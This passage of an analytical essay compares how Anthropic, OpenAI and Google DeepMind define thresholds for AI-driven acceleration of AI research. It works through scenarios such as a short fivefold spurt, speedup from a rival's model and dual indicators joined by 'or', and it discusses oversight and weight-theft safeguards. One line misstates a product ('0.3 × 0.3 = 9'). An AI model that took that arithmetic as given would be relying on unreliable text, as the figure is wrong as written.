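provided that *s* is more than one half. A doubled pace is enough only if AI accounts for the whole gain. At 80 percent, the share that METR tentatively estimated for Anthropic, the pace has to be about 2.7 times the old one. At 60 percent it has to be six times, and at 50 percent or less no pace is high enough.

This makes the comparison with a world without AI much stricter than Anthropic's separate condition on causes, which requires only that the doubling be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation. Many people would call half of a gain substantial. Anthropic's August risk report, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, describes the trigger more loosely, as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", which compares progress only with a past pace. By that description, the company in this case has met the numerical test.

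The rule assumes that the contributions add up, but they may multiply. If extra chips and AI would each double the pace alone, together they would quadruple it. Removing either would then lose two thirds of the gain, so their shares would add up to 133 percent. Anthropic does not specify how to divide the credit. If the two together only double the pace, the method makes no difference, since an even split by multiplication gives each a factor of about 1.4, which is still below 2. Lorica takes METR's findings as a reason to settle what counts as AI-driven self-improvement.

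Whether the model reaches OpenAI's High level is a close call. Under the square-root relation, AI has to increase research labor by 80 to 100 percent to make progress 1.33 to 1.4 times as fast. That is roughly equivalent to giving each researcher a colleague, so the answer depends on how much an assistant contributes. The overall acceleration, which a model helped cause, matches the doubling in Google DeepMind's 2025 example. But Google DeepMind's wording leaves open whether the whole acceleration has to be substantial or only the model's part.

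### Two months at five times the pace

A fivefold pace for two months brings ten months' worth of progress, but it is too short for OpenAI's lagging indicator.

Anthropic's answer would depend on when it made the decision. Over a full year, two months at five times the old pace and ten at the old pace bring

2 × 5 + 10 × 1 = 20

months' worth of progress, or 1.67 times the normal amount. But over any period of up to eight months that includes the whole spurt, progress is at least double. Anthropic defines doubling by the example of two years' progress in one, but it does not say that it has to wait a year. In the second month, it could reasonably observe a doubled pace and expect further acceleration. Six months later it could not.

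Google DeepMind's acceleration level has no minimum duration. It covers a model that "has been used" to accelerate progress, so it applies only once the effect appears, but it still applies after progress slows down. Whether that is excessive depends on why progress slowed. The danger may have passed if the researchers ran out of easy improvements, but it could return with the next delivery if they ran out of chips.

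A spurt this short would be hard to recognize. On Anthropic's internal capability index, which had been rising about 15 points a year, it would add 12.5 points instead of the usual 2.5. If the whole gain appeared in one new model, it would look like the one-time jump that dprkay saw when Mythos arrived. Only later models would show whether the faster pace had continued.

### A speedup from somebody else's model

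OpenAI and Google DeepMind assess their own models, so their triggers would not apply if their staff made faster progress by using a rival's model. However, Google DeepMind may use its own research progress to assess its models, and in this case it would first have to subtract what the rival's model had contributed.

Anthropic's replacement route refers to "our models", but its acceleration route mentions only the pace of AI progress and the automation of research. Read literally, the acceleration route would apply if Anthropic's researchers doubled their pace with a rival's model. It might even apply if only the rival had accelerated, because the text does not specify whose progress has to double.

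But Anthropic also intends the threshold to define its "highly capable" models, and in this case it might not own one, so the acceleration route probably covers more than Anthropic meant it to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses the company's redefined thresholds under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal".

If a rival's model were accelerating Anthropic's research, some of the safeguards would still make sense. Anthropic's staff could lose track of automated research just as easily as with their own model, so logging and reviewing the work would still be worthwhile. But protecting Anthropic's own weights would do little to prevent theft of the rival's model.

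### The argument for acting on ability

A capability wording lets a developer prepare before any harm occurs. OpenAI explains the general reason in its framework, which is that experience from past deployments is useful for existing risks, but a new kind of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened. A capability wording also keeps a developer from staying below the threshold just by limiting what its staff do with a model.

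The best objection is Google DeepMind's argument against very expensive security at its acceleration level, which is that stolen weights would be less useful without the workflows around them. This is convincing for a model that helps experienced researchers, because the thief would not get the researchers or their tools, but it is weaker for a model that can replace the researchers.

Measurement is a growing problem for capability wordings too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it. One of the main attractions of a capability threshold was that a developer could test a model in advance, but as tests get less informative,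 the threshold depends more on judgment.

### The argument for waiting for an effect

A realized wording is closer to one of the harms that developers fear, progress too fast for people to control. It does not apply to a model that scores very well on tests but never speeds up research, so a company would not slow its work over a danger that bottlenecks had prevented. In the chip-shortage case, a threshold based on output per researcher would apply even though the overall pace had barely changed.

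Google DeepMind gives another reason for looking at its own record. It does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so what its own researchers achieve with a model should be a good guide to what anybody could achieve. This differs from weapons, where attackers may work much harder than the developer's testers to get dangerous help from a model, and testers who find no such help have to be cautious about ruling it out.

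But this argument holds only if the company's researchers are free to use the model as well as they can. It fails for the unused model and is weak for one that staff have had for only a few weeks. An effect can also be hard to see while it is happening, as Anthropic has acknowledged from its own experience.

The pace of progress also doesn't fully measure the harm, because oversight can weaken while a chip shortage holds progress back. A realized wording could cover that danger too, but only if it referred to the share of research that people no longer review, which no current trigger does.

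### Forecasts inside the trigger

Anthropic's projection clause is meant to combine the two approaches by letting the company act on an effect it expects. But the clause has no time limit, so whether the company has crossed the threshold depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast and this factor grows by 4 percent a month. It will reach the threshold of 2 in a little over four months. On the same forecast, a company that looks six months ahead has crossed the threshold, but one that looks three months ahead has not.

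The trigger would be easier to check if Anthropic committed to a rule such as "more likely than not within six months" and published its forecasts once they were no longer sensitive. Outsiders could then see whether Anthropic tended to predict acceleration too late. The clause would still not cover a model that the company had firmly decided not to use, because the company would expect no acceleration from it.

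OpenAI instead commits to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before it makes a formal decision. This lets readers distinguish its predictions from its findings about the present. But committing to start work on safeguards is weaker than committing to have them in place.

### Two indicators joined by "or"

OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's threshold both pair an ability with an effect, and either one is enough. This reduces the chance of missing a danger but increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose that each indicator has a 30 percent chance of missing a real danger and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, and that their errors are independent. The pair misses the danger only

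0.3 × 0.3 = 9

percent of the time, but gives a false alarm 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19 percent of the time. The actual benefit is probably smaller, because the errors are related. If a company underestimates its models in tests, for example, it may also give them too little credit for its progress.

Having two alternative conditions also doesn't make a threshold easy to meet if both are demanding. A model that tripled the pace of research would meet neither part of OpenAI's definition of Critical unless it was also superhuman. Anthropic's two conditions divide the cases more usefully. A model that could replace the whole research staff would probably double the pace if the company used it, so the replacement condition matters mainly when the company doesn't use the model or when a bottleneck keeps progress slow.

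### Separate levels for ability and effect

Google DeepMind has separate levels for acceleration and automation, which lets it attach different safeguards to each. In principle this is the best of the three designs, because protection against theft should depend on what a model could do for a thief, while closer review of the developer's own research should depend on how much of that research AI is doing.

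Google DeepMind's levels don't quite follow this logic, because the acceleration level still requires protection against theft only after a model has had an effect. Restoring "can" to that level would be simpler than relying on an alert threshold, and would cover the unused model that could triple the pace.

Anthropic may be moving toward a similar separation. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company wrote in an October roadmap that policies to stop the deployment of dangerous models may also need to address the pace of AI development. A separate framework for pace would fit the situation in November, when Anthropic judged that its newest model was below the threshold but the company was above it. It would also let Anthropic count a speedup from a rival's model without deciding which of its own models was "highly capable".
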